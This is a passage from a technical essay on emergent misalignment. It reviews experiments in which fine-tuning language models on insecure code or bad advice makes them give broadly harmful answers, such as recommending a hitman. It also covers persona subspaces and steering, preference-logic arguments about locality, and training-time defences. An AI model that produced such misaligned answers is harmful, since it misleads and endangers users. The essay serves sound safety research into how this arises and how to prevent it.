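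Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each subject, the differences mostly lay along a few directions, and Nadaf kept the main four. All the combinations of these four directions form a subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. Suppose that the columns of U₁ and U₂ are the directions for two subjects, each of length one and at right angles to the others for the same subject. Their overlap is

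¼ ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖².

The overlap score is the sum of the squares of the 16 cosines between the directions in one set and those in the other, divided by four. It is 1 when the two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average for the six pairs of subjects was 0.513, compared with 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for two random subspaces. Qwen therefore represents a reckless writer in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code, even before fine-tuning on bad data. The shared part is mostly distinct from writing style, with an overlap of 0.182. By themselves, these results show that the model registers the description, but not whether it would act accordingly.

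For behaviour, Nadaf's main measure is the average margin over n unrelated questions,

M = (1/n) Σ [log p(aᵢ⁺ | qᵢ) − log p(aᵢ⁻ | qᵢ)],

where aᵢ⁺ is a misaligned answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is an aligned one of similar length. Nadaf took both answers from models that were already misaligned. If the aligned answers had come from the original Qwen, the margin could have risen merely because fine-tuning changed the model's style. At the start M was −79.44, so the original model strongly favoured the aligned answers on average. It also gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the standard questions. A misalignment rate of zero cannot show whether the first training step makes such answers slightly more likely, but the margin can.

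### What the first training step does

The optimiser that Nadaf used, Adam, starts by moving every weight by practically the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. For a dataset D with loss L, the direction of this first step is

u = −sign(∇L),

and its effect on the margin is the inner product

R = ⟨∇M, u⟩.

Here ∇M is the margin's gradient, and R is the rate at which the first step raises the margin. R is found by multiplying the gradient's value for each weight by the direction in which training moves that weight, then adding up the results. A negative R would mean that the step makes aligned answers relatively more likely.

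The cosine in the next table is R rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A cosine of 0.02 is not negligible here, because with about ten billion weights, two unrelated directions will almost always have a cosine much closer to zero.

| Text used for the first step | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code for teaching purposes | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
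| Benign chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with requests and replies mismatched | 0.0317 |
| None (random direction) | 0.000003 |

Insecure code raises the margin slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose. Models trained on the educational version were a control in Betley and colleagues' original experiment, and they stayed aligned on the standard questions. The gap is about 7 per cent of the effect the two datasets share, and it has the same sign in 69 per cent of the 75 groups of test questions. So the assistant's apparent intent makes some difference from the first step, as the inference account predicts.

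But benign chat raises the margin more than insecure code does, and mismatched requests and replies raise it even more. So most of the effect cannot come from evidence that the speaker is bad. Nadaf does not know what causes it, and accepts that this large common component fits the accumulation account.

The first step also predicted which questions' margins would rise most by the end of training, with correlations of about 0.8. But the first step on one dataset predicted the results of training on the other almost as well, so these correlations mainly show that some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the code was for.

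The effect of intent disappeared in the answers themselves. After 375 steps, judges classed as misaligned between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers from the models trained on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent from those trained on educational code. If anything, this reverses the original result. If the judged answers are a more trustworthy measure than the margin, there is little support here for a special effect of bad intent.

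### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf's interventions give stronger evidence for the inference account. During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations at three of the model's 48 layers. If h is the list of activations at one of these layers and the columns of Q are the subspace's directions there, the operation is

h ← h − QQᵀh.

The term QQᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace. In two dimensions, for example, removing the horizontal direction would turn the point (3, 4) into (0, 4). During training, the model could therefore use every direction except those in the subspace. Nadaf stopped removing the subspace before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without access to it.

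Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to a set of broad questions 27.7 per cent of the time. Removing the subspace during training reduced the rate to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf mentions that Drake and Eberstadt did the same with models of two other sizes, using a different fine-tuning method, and that misalignment fell in both.

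In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace's main direction to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning it. As the dose increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of the answers were coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no such effect. This shows that the original model could already produce misaligned answers on many subjects when its activations were pushed in this direction, though fine-tuning may not push them in the same way.

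Removing the subspace during training comes closer to showing that, but it also eliminated the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may have avoided broad misalignment only because it never learned the narrow lesson and so had nothing to spread. Nadaf cannot rule this out, or the possibility that the intervention removed the ability to represent a bad character of any kind. The score does not settle the matter because it comes from the same alignment judgements as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned also lowers it.

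Nadaf also tried removing the subspace from the updates to certain weights. Broad misalignment was 26.6 per cent with this filter and 26.7 per cent without it, and the model still learned most of the narrow behaviour. So filtering the directions that the activations use out of those weight updates was not enough to prevent the spread. Editing the weights after training also failed. In one trained model, subtracting the persona component removed only 0.3 per cent of the total weight change, and the misalignment remained.

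Other results suggest that the change can also spread outside the subspace. Removing the subspace from the activations of a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, its misalignment rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent.

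Nadaf's evidence on dividing bad data among more subjects is mixed. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subjects and combined four separately trained adapters, keeping the total amount of data the same. Training on all four subjects together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than combining the adapters did, which supports the inference account. But the log-probability of aligned answers rose too, and the full margin between the two was 9.2 lower with joint training. Among the judged answers, the misalignment rate was 26.9 per cent after training on four subjects and averaged 15.4 per cent after training on one, but this difference could be due to chance.

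Nadaf concludes that any fine-tuning causes a broad drift, and that the inference account explains a small additional tilt towards misalignment. Nadaf's own measurements all come from one 14B model fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. That model had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace may have come from that training rather than from pre-training text.

### Distance from the training data

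In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues object to persona-based explanations. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and gave them 822 real user prompts that could plausibly draw a harmful answer.

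For each prompt, they measured its distance from the training data in the model as it was before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(a, c),

where a is the prompt's activations and c is the average of the training prompts' activations. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. The further a prompt was from the training data, the lower the score tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, against −0.07 for the original models.

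This makes the spread look much less mysterious, but the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues put prompts with similar distances into groups of up to 20 and correlated the groups' averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also report the result from the best layer, though they found the same pattern in many others. For the three advice datasets, distance was linked to how open-ended a prompt was, and an open-ended prompt leaves more room for a harmful answer. This explanation doesn't work for insecure code, where that link was weak.

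Zhang and colleagues' findings support the general idea, though their figures are lower. Using the activations of questions before fine-tuning, they could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. They also found that training changed the activations of training prompts and test questions in similar directions. At one of the two layers they examined, the similarity depended strongly on how much the two kinds of prompt had overlapped before training. They argue that a model trained only on harmful replies has too few contrasting examples to learn when not to reply that way. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about the speaker. However, their activation results come from only three combinations of training and test data, all with Qwen models.

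Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with instructing the original models to be evil, using four models and 2,000 unfiltered prompts. After fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.745. Under the evil instruction it averaged −0.082, but individual models ranged from −0.663 to +0.693. They infer that fine-tuning does something different from switching a model to a general evil persona.

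That is a good argument against a complete switch. But a persona could also become active to different degrees, most strongly when a prompt resembles the conversations in which training reinforced it. The persona account would then predict the same relation with distance. Distance can predict where behaviour learned from insecure code will appear, but it doesn't explain why that behaviour would include recommending a hitman, which a shared representation of bad speakers would explain.

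When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the model's answers could become much more or less evil, and distance again did not predict which. They could predict these changes better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts. But this method requires fine-tuning the model first, so it doesn't show that the outcome was predictable before fine-tuning.

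### Is there a shared misalignment direction?

If fine-tuning on different bad datasets always strengthened the same persona, it should change the activations in similar ways. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does. The misalignment directions of models trained on different subjects mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. Nadaf found comparable agreement among three misaligned versions of Qwen, which scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

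*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* extends the comparison to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In three versions of a small Qwen model, the same three heads were among the five that contributed most to misalignment. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model, misalignment rates on nine test questions fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent after medical training, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent after financial training and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent after sports training.

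However, Nadaf and the attention-head study both used datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues point out that these datasets lie close together in the models' activation space and that all three consist of people asking for advice, so they tested data in other formats. In Olmo, an open model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. When the researchers rewrote the medical content as programming exercises, the direction changed too, with a cosine of 0.46 between the two versions in a Qwen model. Training on the code version of a dataset also produced less misalignment than training on the advice version.

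Directions from different formats were not interchangeable. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent.

These results show that no single direction explains every case. The cases could still involve related persona features, because a misalignment direction is an average difference in activations and can mix a change of persona with a change of format. Wang and colleagues found that a toxic persona feature rose in GPT-4o after training on insecure code and after training on bad advice, although the other features that rose with it differed. Nadaf's subspaces for code and advice also overlapped, but Nadaf obtained them from descriptions of reckless writers, so they do not show that training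 on insecure code uses the same subspace.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the spread depends on which part of the network training changes. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice, in some cases updating only three layers. In 48 of 50 comparisons, a given rise in unsafe answers on the training subject came with a smaller rise on other subjects when they updated the last three layers than when they updated the first three. Early layers may contain representations that later layers use on many subjects, which would fit the inference account. But early weights may also serve more tasks, as the accumulation account requires.

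The result did not hold for excessive flattery. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users on legal or medical questions, the flattery spread to other subjects at nearly its full rate, whichever of the two sets of layers they updated. An explanation based on a bad speaker therefore has to allow for differences between traits as well as between datasets.

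## Which assumption of the upgrade logic fails

Shared weights and personas could explain how training on code affects a model's advice, but they don't show which part of the logic of preference upgrade that result contradicts. The answer depends on what counts as a world, an order and a trigger when the logic is applied to a language model. Van Benthem and Liu wrote long before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and Betley and colleagues were not testing a logic, so neither group made the argument that connects their work.

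### The counterexample

Let a world be a pair (q, a) of a prompt and an answer. By Chen and colleagues' convention, (q, b) is at least as good as (q, a) if the model is at least as likely to answer q with b as with a. Worlds with different prompts can stay incomparable, because their answers are never alternatives to each other. The trigger φ is "the answer contains insecure code".

Now let q be the bored user's message, g a harmless reply and h a harmful one, both without code. Since φ is false at (q, g) and at (q, h), locality requires that

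(q, g) ≤′ (q, h) exactly when (q, g) ≤ (q, h).

Suppose the original model ranks g strictly above h. A local upgrade for insecure code must preserve that ranking, so if the fine-tuned model gives h at least the probability of g, the change was not local.

In this form, the condition is too easy to violate. A model assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible answers, many of them nearly tied, so almost any training, including training on secure code, will reverse the order of some pair that agrees on φ. The condition can also miss a large rise in the share of harmful replies, because such a rise need not reorder any pair.

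### Frequencies and points

An order with one best answer cannot describe an agent that answers badly a fifth of the time, because an agent that always picks the best answer would give the bored user a harmful reply either every time or never. Ties or incomparable answers would allow a mixture of harmful and harmless replies, but the order would not determine how often the agent gives each one.

The "utility update" that van Benthem and Liu mention computes the utilities of new worlds from those of old worlds and events, so that an upgrade can add or subtract points. Points alone would still give one best answer, the one with the highest total, so the proposal also needs a rule that turns points into frequencies. One such rule, which their paper does not contain, treats log-probabilities as the points. An upgrade that adds k points to every answer with insecure code then gives

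p′(a | q) = p(a | q) × exp[k φ(q, a)] / Z(q),

where φ(q, a) is 1 if the answer contains insecure code and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers that agree on φ, the extra factors cancel:

p′(a | q) / p′(b | q) = p(a | q) / p(b | q).

This is a graded version of locality. It requires the margin between such answers to stay the same, so a preference that weakens without reversing also violates it.

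Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes insecure code in reply to 10 per cent of coding prompts. Adding four points to insecure answers multiplies their weight by about 54.6, which raises their share to 86 per cent. Replies to the bored user contain no code, so if 1 per cent of them were harmful before, 1 per cent are harmful afterwards. For that share to reach 20 per cent, the harmful replies would need to gain about 3.2 points over the harmless ones, although none of these replies contains the trigger.

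The rise in misaligned answers that Betley and colleagues measured in GPT-4o is inconsistent with graded locality. But exact equality is too strict a test, since Nadaf found that training on insecure code and training on its educational version both raised the margin on average. Nadaf also notes that a margin can change because the aligned answer has become less probable for reasons unrelated to misalignment. The comparison with the secure-code models is better evidence, because drift common to all training on code cannot explain why the insecure-code models differ from them.

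### Three assumptions

The expectation that fine-tuning changes only its target can involve three separate assumptions:

- Visible trigger: the training examples promote the proposition that anyone can see in them, here "the answer contains insecure code".
- Locality: worlds that agree on the trigger keep their old order or, in the graded version, their old relative probabilities.
- Old vocabulary: every claim about the new preferences is equivalent to some claim about the old ones, as the reduction axioms guarantee for upgrades.

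If the visible-trigger and locality assumptions are both true, training on insecure code should leave the harmless and harmful replies to the bored user unchanged. The experiments contradict this prediction, so at least one of the two assumptions is false, but the experiments alone do not show which. They also do not test the old-vocabulary assumption, because the prediction does not depend on it.

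A change can have a reduction axiom without being local. Van Benthem and Liu mention a command operator from Yamada's work on obligations, which they write as R := R ; ?A. It keeps only the links that end at worlds where A is true. Its axiom follows from the laws they use for suggestions:

⟨R ; ?A⟩χ ↔ ⟨R⟩(A ∧ χ).

Let A be "the answer contains insecure code". The command deletes every link that ends at a world where A is false. This includes the link from the harmful reply to the harmless one, neither of which contains code, so the agent no longer ranks the harmless reply higher. The command also deletes the link from each code-free world to itself, so the result is no longer a preference order. Still, the example shows that a simple, fully axiomatised command about code can disturb comparisons between answers without code.

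If the vocabulary is rich enough, no experiment could refute the old-vocabulary assumption. Suppose there are finitely many worlds and each has a name. Any new relation is then a finite list of links of the form "from the world named i to the world named j", and van Benthem and Liu's theorem about definable changes gives reduction axioms for it. The assumption therefore rules something out only if the vocabulary is limited. Suppose it has a word for insecure code but none for any factual difference between the possible replies to the bored user. An upgrade written in that vocabulary can keep the ranking of those replies, make them tie or make them incomparable, but it cannot reverse the ranking, because no test in the vocabulary distinguishes the replies. Nadaf's persona subspace exists before fine-tuning on bad data, which is some evidence that the model could already represent a relevant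 difference between them.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

A defender of the logic can reply that it describes ideal agents, and that training a network is something else. Van Benthem and Liu point to a gap between actual events and the idealised changes in their models. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* describes a related mismatch, which is that belief revision usually requires an agent to adopt each new input fully, and this would be a poor way to learn from noisy data. On this reply, the theorem that suggestions and commands are local can still hold, but it gives us no reason to expect fine-tuning to be local.

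It would also be wrong to conclude that this kind of logic cannot describe training. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, proved reduction axioms for a simple learning rule, due to Donald Hebb, that strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active. Their networks are small idealisations in which each neuron is either on or off and signals pass in one direction. Let Prop(S) be the set of neurons that end up active when the neurons in S are switched on, and Reach(S) the set that can be reached from S along any connections. The researchers train the network on input A by applying Hebb's rule until further repetitions make no difference to which neurons become active. The response to another input B is then

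Prop′(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))).

If inputs A and B activate no neurons in common before training, training on A leaves the response to B unchanged. If they share some, then after training B also activates every neuron that responded to A and is downstream of the shared ones.

A made-up network with four neurons shows the effect. Input c stands for a coding request and input b for the bored user's message. Both activate a shared neuron s, but at first only c activates neuron m. Training on c strengthens the connection from s to m, because c activates both. Afterwards, b activates m through s. The response to b has changed although b never appeared in training, and the formula predicts this change exactly from the network as it was before training.

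The reduction still holds in this setting, but whether unrelated inputs are protected depends on which neurons they share, regardless of what the inputs are about. Applying the example to GPT-4o would be a large step, because the rule that Schultz Kisby and colleagues interpret as an upgrade of plausibility involves no target answers or errors, whereas language models learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error. In *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning*, a 2024 talk, Schultz Kisby leaves the question of what kind of preference upgrade backpropagation is to future work.

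### A trigger that includes the author

Another defence keeps locality but drops the assumption that the trigger is visible. Perhaps the training examples promoted ψ, the proposition that "the answer is what a careless or malicious author would give". ψ is true of the harmful reply to the bored user but false of the harmless one, so locality no longer requires their order to stay the same. An upgrade for ψ can then change that order without breaking any axiom.

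*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation that suits this defence. It attributes emergent misalignment to a change in the model's character, meaning its stable tendencies across subjects, rather than to the spread of isolated errors. But the defence depends on which explanation is correct. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds. Those based on a persona or on the intent implied by the data suggest a trigger of this sort, a proposition that the examples promoted. An explanation based on properties of the training process need not supply one.

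Nobody can read ψ off the code, since models trained on the same code in the educational control stayed aligned on the standard questions. The trigger must therefore depend on the request as well as the answer. That is no problem for the logic, since a world here includes the prompt, but a developer who inspects only the code cannot tell which proposition it will promote. (Nadaf's judged answers did not show this contrast, so the support for ψ is uneven across models.)

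If we could choose the trigger after seeing the results, the defence might fit any result. With one trigger, it still rules some out. A trigger divides worlds into two groups, and locality preserves the order within each. Among any three answers to a prompt, at least two must belong to the same group, so if training reverses all three comparisons between them, no single trigger can make the change local. However, a series of upgrades with different triggers creates more groups, and with enough triggers every answer has its own group, so locality no longer rules out any change in their order.

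The graded version is easier to test. If ψ is the only trigger, every answer that a careless or malicious author would give must gain the same number of points relative to other answers. Zhang and colleagues observe that misalignment rates differ between questions, but equal gains could still produce such differences. With a gain of 3.2 points, a harmful share of 1 per cent rises to about 20 per cent, but a share of 0.01 per cent rises only to about 0.25 per cent. Uneven rates alone do not refute the defence. It would be weakened if answers that fit a bad author equally well gained very different numbers of points. The different patterns of misbehaviour after training on code and on bad advice suggest that at least the trigger varies with the dataset.

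### A change of belief

Perhaps the model's beliefs changed while its ranking of worlds stayed the same. Someone who learns that it will rain may cancel a trip without liking sunny trips any less. In van Benthem and Liu's logic, learning a fact likewise leaves the preference order unchanged. The logic also includes a formula for regret, which is true when an agent knows that p but p is false in some world at least as good as the actual one.

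This defence requires adding a hidden fact to each world, such as whether the conversation is a sincere request for help or a scene with a villain in it. A model could rank the harmless reply higher in the sincere conversation and the harmful reply higher in the villain's scene, both before and after training. If training makes it treat the villain's scene as more likely, it will give harmful replies more often even though its ranking of complete worlds hasn't changed. Nadaf's inference account has a similar structure, in which the training examples are evidence about the author.

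This description is consistent, but experiments on the model's answers cannot confirm it. The probability of a reply depends on both the probability the model assigns to each setting and how it answers in that setting, and fine-tuning could have changed either. The description also implies that fine-tuning was not a preference upgrade for insecure code. A developer who wanted to change only the code would find that the advice had changed too.

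### A change of lifting

A defender could also say that the lifting (the rule for comparing sets of worlds) changed, but the ranking of worlds did not. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) gives an example based on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths.

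In both cases they rank 600 survivors above 200, and 200 above none. According to Chang, talk of survivors makes people compare the worst outcomes, where 200 is better than none, while talk of deaths makes them compare the best outcomes, where 600 is better than 200.

Chang proves that no change in the ranking of worlds can imitate such a switch. Let l and l′ be two liftings, and write A l(R) B when l, applied to the order R, relates the set A to the set B. Chang requires both liftings to respect single worlds:

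{a} l(R) {b} exactly when a R b.

Suppose that replacing R with another order R′ while keeping l always has the same effect as switching to l′ while keeping R, so that A l(R′) B holds exactly when A l′(R) B does, for all sets A and B and every order R. When A and B have one member each, the left side becomes a R′ b and the right side becomes a R b, so R′ and R are the same order. It follows that l and l′ always agree, so they are the same lifting. A real change of lifting therefore needs its own description, and Chang extends the language with names for liftings and gives complete axioms for the extended language.

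The condition on single worlds also limits what a change of lifting can explain, although Chang does not discuss language models. Both liftings must rank {a} against {b} as the order ranks a against b, so switching between them cannot change any comparison between two worlds. The harmless and harmful replies to the bored user in the counterexample are single worlds, so if training reverses their order, a new lifting is not the reason. Misalignment rates do compare sets of answers, but the researchers add up the probabilities the same way before and after training, so no lifting changes there either.

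The defence is easier to maintain if each answer is treated as a set of possible outcomes. Taking expired medicine, for example, might entertain the bored user or poison them. An agent that switched from comparing answers by their worst outcomes to comparing them by their best could start to favour suggesting the medicine, while still ranking every outcome as before. To test this, researchers would have to measure how a model ranks outcomes separately from how it ranks answers, but the insecure-code experiments measured only answers.

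## Minimal change in weights and in output probabilities

Locality is a condition on rankings, but training adjusts weights. Even in a model with two weights, training that moves the weights as little as possible can change answers it didn't target.

### The smallest update to a linear score

Suppose a model gives each input x the score w · x, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Training has to raise the score of one input x by an amount δ. An update Δw does this when

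Δw · x = δ.

Many updates satisfy this equation. Each is the sum of a part that points along x and a part at right angles to x. The part at right angles doesn't affect the score of x but makes the update longer, so the shortest update leaves it out:

Δw = δx / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is x · x, the squared length of x. The same update changes the score of another input z by

Δw · z = δ (x · z) / ‖x‖².

The side effect is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs, so it disappears only if they are at right angles.

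Let x = (1, 1) be a coding request and z = (0, 1) the bored user's message. The first feature could stand for programming content and the second, which both inputs share, for a person wanting help. If the coding request's score has to change by 1, the smallest weight update is (0.5, 0.5), which also changes the bored user's score by 0.5. To keep that score fixed, the update has to leave the second weight unchanged and add 1 to the first, which gives (1, 0). This update is more local than the smallest one but also longer, with a length of 1 compared with 0.71.

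Protecting z makes the update 1/sin θ times as long, where θ is the angle between x and z (45 degrees here). At 10 degrees, the local update would be 5.8 times as long as the smallest update, and if x and z pointed the same way, no local update would exist. Protecting several inputs can also make the lesson impossible to learn. If the score of (1, 0) must stay the same as well, neither weight can change. A local update exists only if x is not a weighted sum of the protected inputs.

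Ordinary gradient descent finds the smallest update by default. If the loss is the squared error on x, every gradient is a multiple of x, so training can only move the old weights along x. Adam, the optimiser in Nadaf's experiments, instead starts by moving every weight by about the same amount. If x were (1, 3), the shortest update would be (0.1, 0.3), but equal steps would lead to (0.25, 0.25). That update is slightly longer, though it minimises the largest change to any single weight. As with Hamming distance between worlds, the size of an update depends on the chosen measure.

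### What the linear case leaves out

A network's scores are not linear in its weights, but over a small enough step they nearly are, and gradients then play the part of the inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the relation, following Ren and Sutherland. After one training step on prompt x with answer y, the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply to another prompt x′ change by approximately

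−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

Here η is the step size. G is the rate at which the loss changes with each token's raw score on the training prompt x, and A converts changes in raw scores on x′ into changes in log-probabilities. K, the neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the raw scores on x′ and those on x. If these inner products are all zero, the step does not change the log-probabilities on x′, to this approximation.

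Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for such a connection between insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from each of two models that other researchers had trained on insecure code. They then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples matched the gradients of those answers. A random insecure example matched better than a random secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. Because both models were already misaligned, these figures don't show that the connection existed when training began.

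The linear approximation can sometimes describe a whole fine-tuning run. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often worked when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), the approximation does not automatically hold during fine-tuning, but a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it accurate.

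Outside the linear regime, a zero inner product at the start offers little protection. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can begin at right angles to the weight directions that matter for safety and then curve into them. A made-up example with two weights, a and b, shows how. Suppose the training loss is −a − γab, both weights start at zero, and only b affects safety. The gradient for b is zero at the start, so training at first raises only a, which reaches about t after time t. As a grows, the gradient for b becomes about −γt, so b reaches about γt²/2. If the damage to safety is λb²/2, it comes to about λγ²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does about 16 times the damage.

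Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same fourth power for the early part of training. They assume that the original model is ideal on certain skills, that a few sensitive directions control those skills, and that the curvature of the training loss connects the new task to them. The theorem shows that checking the first step is not enough, but it doesn't establish that insecure code and advice are connected in this way.

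Pretraining also affects which update counts as smallest. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study diagonal linear networks, in which products of weights from two layers determine each feature's coefficient. After pretraining they reset the network so that its output starts at zero, then fine-tune it until it fits the new data exactly. Many sets of coefficients would fit. They prove that training selects the set with the smallest penalty, and that the form of the penalty depends on the initial weights. In three limiting cases it is:

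- the ordinary length of the list of coefficients;
- the sum of their absolute values, which favours using few features;
- the sum of their squares, each divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient, which favours features that pretraining relied on.

The last of these can make the side effect in the two-weight example larger or smaller. Suppose that pretraining gave programming content a coefficient of 4 and wanting help a coefficient of 1. Training then minimises a²/4 + b² subject to a + b = 1, which gives (0.8, 0.2), so the bored user's score moves by 0.2. Swapping the two pretrained coefficients gives (0.2, 0.8), so the score moves by 0.8, even though the training example and the required change are the same. Under the sum of absolute values, the local update (1, 0) and the spreading update (0.5, 0.5) both have size 1.

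These formulas are exact only for very simple networks. Anguita and colleagues found that the scale of the initial weights also affected what an image classifier learned from fine-tuning, but they did not test language models.

Whether a language model can easily reach a narrow solution is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues tried to find one by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run with better broad alignment and a similar or lower training loss. Reddy and colleagues report an explanation from other researchers, who argue that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one.

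### The smallest change in output probabilities

Change can instead be measured in the probabilities of the model's answers. Let p be the old probabilities and p′ the new ones. Suppose a developer wants a share m of the answers to every coding prompt to contain insecure code, and otherwise wants as little change as possible. The quantity to minimise is the KL divergence summed over all prompts q:

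Σ D(p′(· | q) ‖ p(· | q)).

Each term involves the answers to only one prompt. No constraint applies to the answers to the bored user, so the best solution makes that term zero by leaving their probabilities unchanged. The same is true of every other prompt outside coding.

It also preserves as much as it can on the coding prompts. If P is the old share of insecure answers to one of these prompts, the divergence splits into

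m ln(m/P) + (1 − m) ln[(1 − m)/(1 − P)] + mD₁ + (1 − m)D₀,

where D₁ is the divergence among the insecure answers and D₀ the divergence among the secure ones. The requirement fixes m but leaves D₁ and D₀ free, so at the minimum both are zero. Any two insecure answers then keep their relative probability, and so do any two secure ones.

The graded version of locality requires this. If the developer sets only the average share of insecure answers across coding prompts, the solution adds the same number of points to every insecure answer, as the graded upgrade for insecure code does. Raising the insecure share from 10 to 86 per cent produces a divergence of about 1.6 on a coding prompt and none on any other prompt.

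Minimizing the change in output probabilities therefore keeps the update local, provided that the network can produce the solution. The two-weight model can, if its score determines how likely a bad answer is. When the sum includes only the coding request and the bored user's message, the update (1, 0) has the smallest divergence because it doesn't change the probabilities of answers to the bored user. The smallest change in the weights was (0.5, 0.5), so minimizing each measure gives a different update of the same model.

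If the sum also includes the input (1, 0), where no change is required, no update can leave the outputs for both other inputs unchanged. For small changes from equal starting probabilities, the divergence on each input is proportional to the square of the change in its score, so the best update minimises a² + b² subject to a + b = 1. This gives (0.5, 0.5) again, with the same side effect. A large network has far more weights than this, but there are also far more prompts on which its output should not change.

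The argument also works only if the sum includes the prompts that need protection. Springer and colleagues prove that, if the original model is ideal at some skill, the loss of that skill equals the average divergence D(p‖p′) on the prompts that exercise it. These prompts may be very different from the fine-tuning prompts, so a small divergence on coding requests does not by itself guarantee anything about how the model answers the bored user.

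Still, the divergence on the training task can predict how much a model forgets elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task with many different distributions over labels. How much it forgot about clothes closely tracked the divergence between its output probabilities on digits before and after fine-tuning (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). The relation was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71). The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting.

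Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would require the smallest divergence. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. Reinforcement learning caused more, but still less than ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute its advantage over fine-tuning to training on the model's own answers, which mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes this advantage to the model's own answers rather than to an explicit KL penalty. It found that ordinary fine-tuning could cause much less forgetting if the researchers generated fresh answers from the model before each pass through the data.

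These experiments measured whether models lost earlier abilities, such as answering knowledge questions or writing programs. A model can keep those abilities and still give harmful advice, such as recommending a hitman. Preferring solutions close to the original model does little to prevent this if the reward favours answers that a bad persona would give, as it did when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad answers.

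### Defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on insecure code and on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security. The penalty was a multiple of the divergence between the original model and the one in training, which they calculated on the training examples. It differs from the sum in the argument above because it acts directly on the answers that training is meant to change, and affects the answer to the bored user only through the weights that the prompts share.

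They compared it with four other methods:

- A feature-distance penalty discourages changes to the model's activations.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to be evil in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and removes it after training.
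- Interleaving mixes ordinary good answers into the training data.

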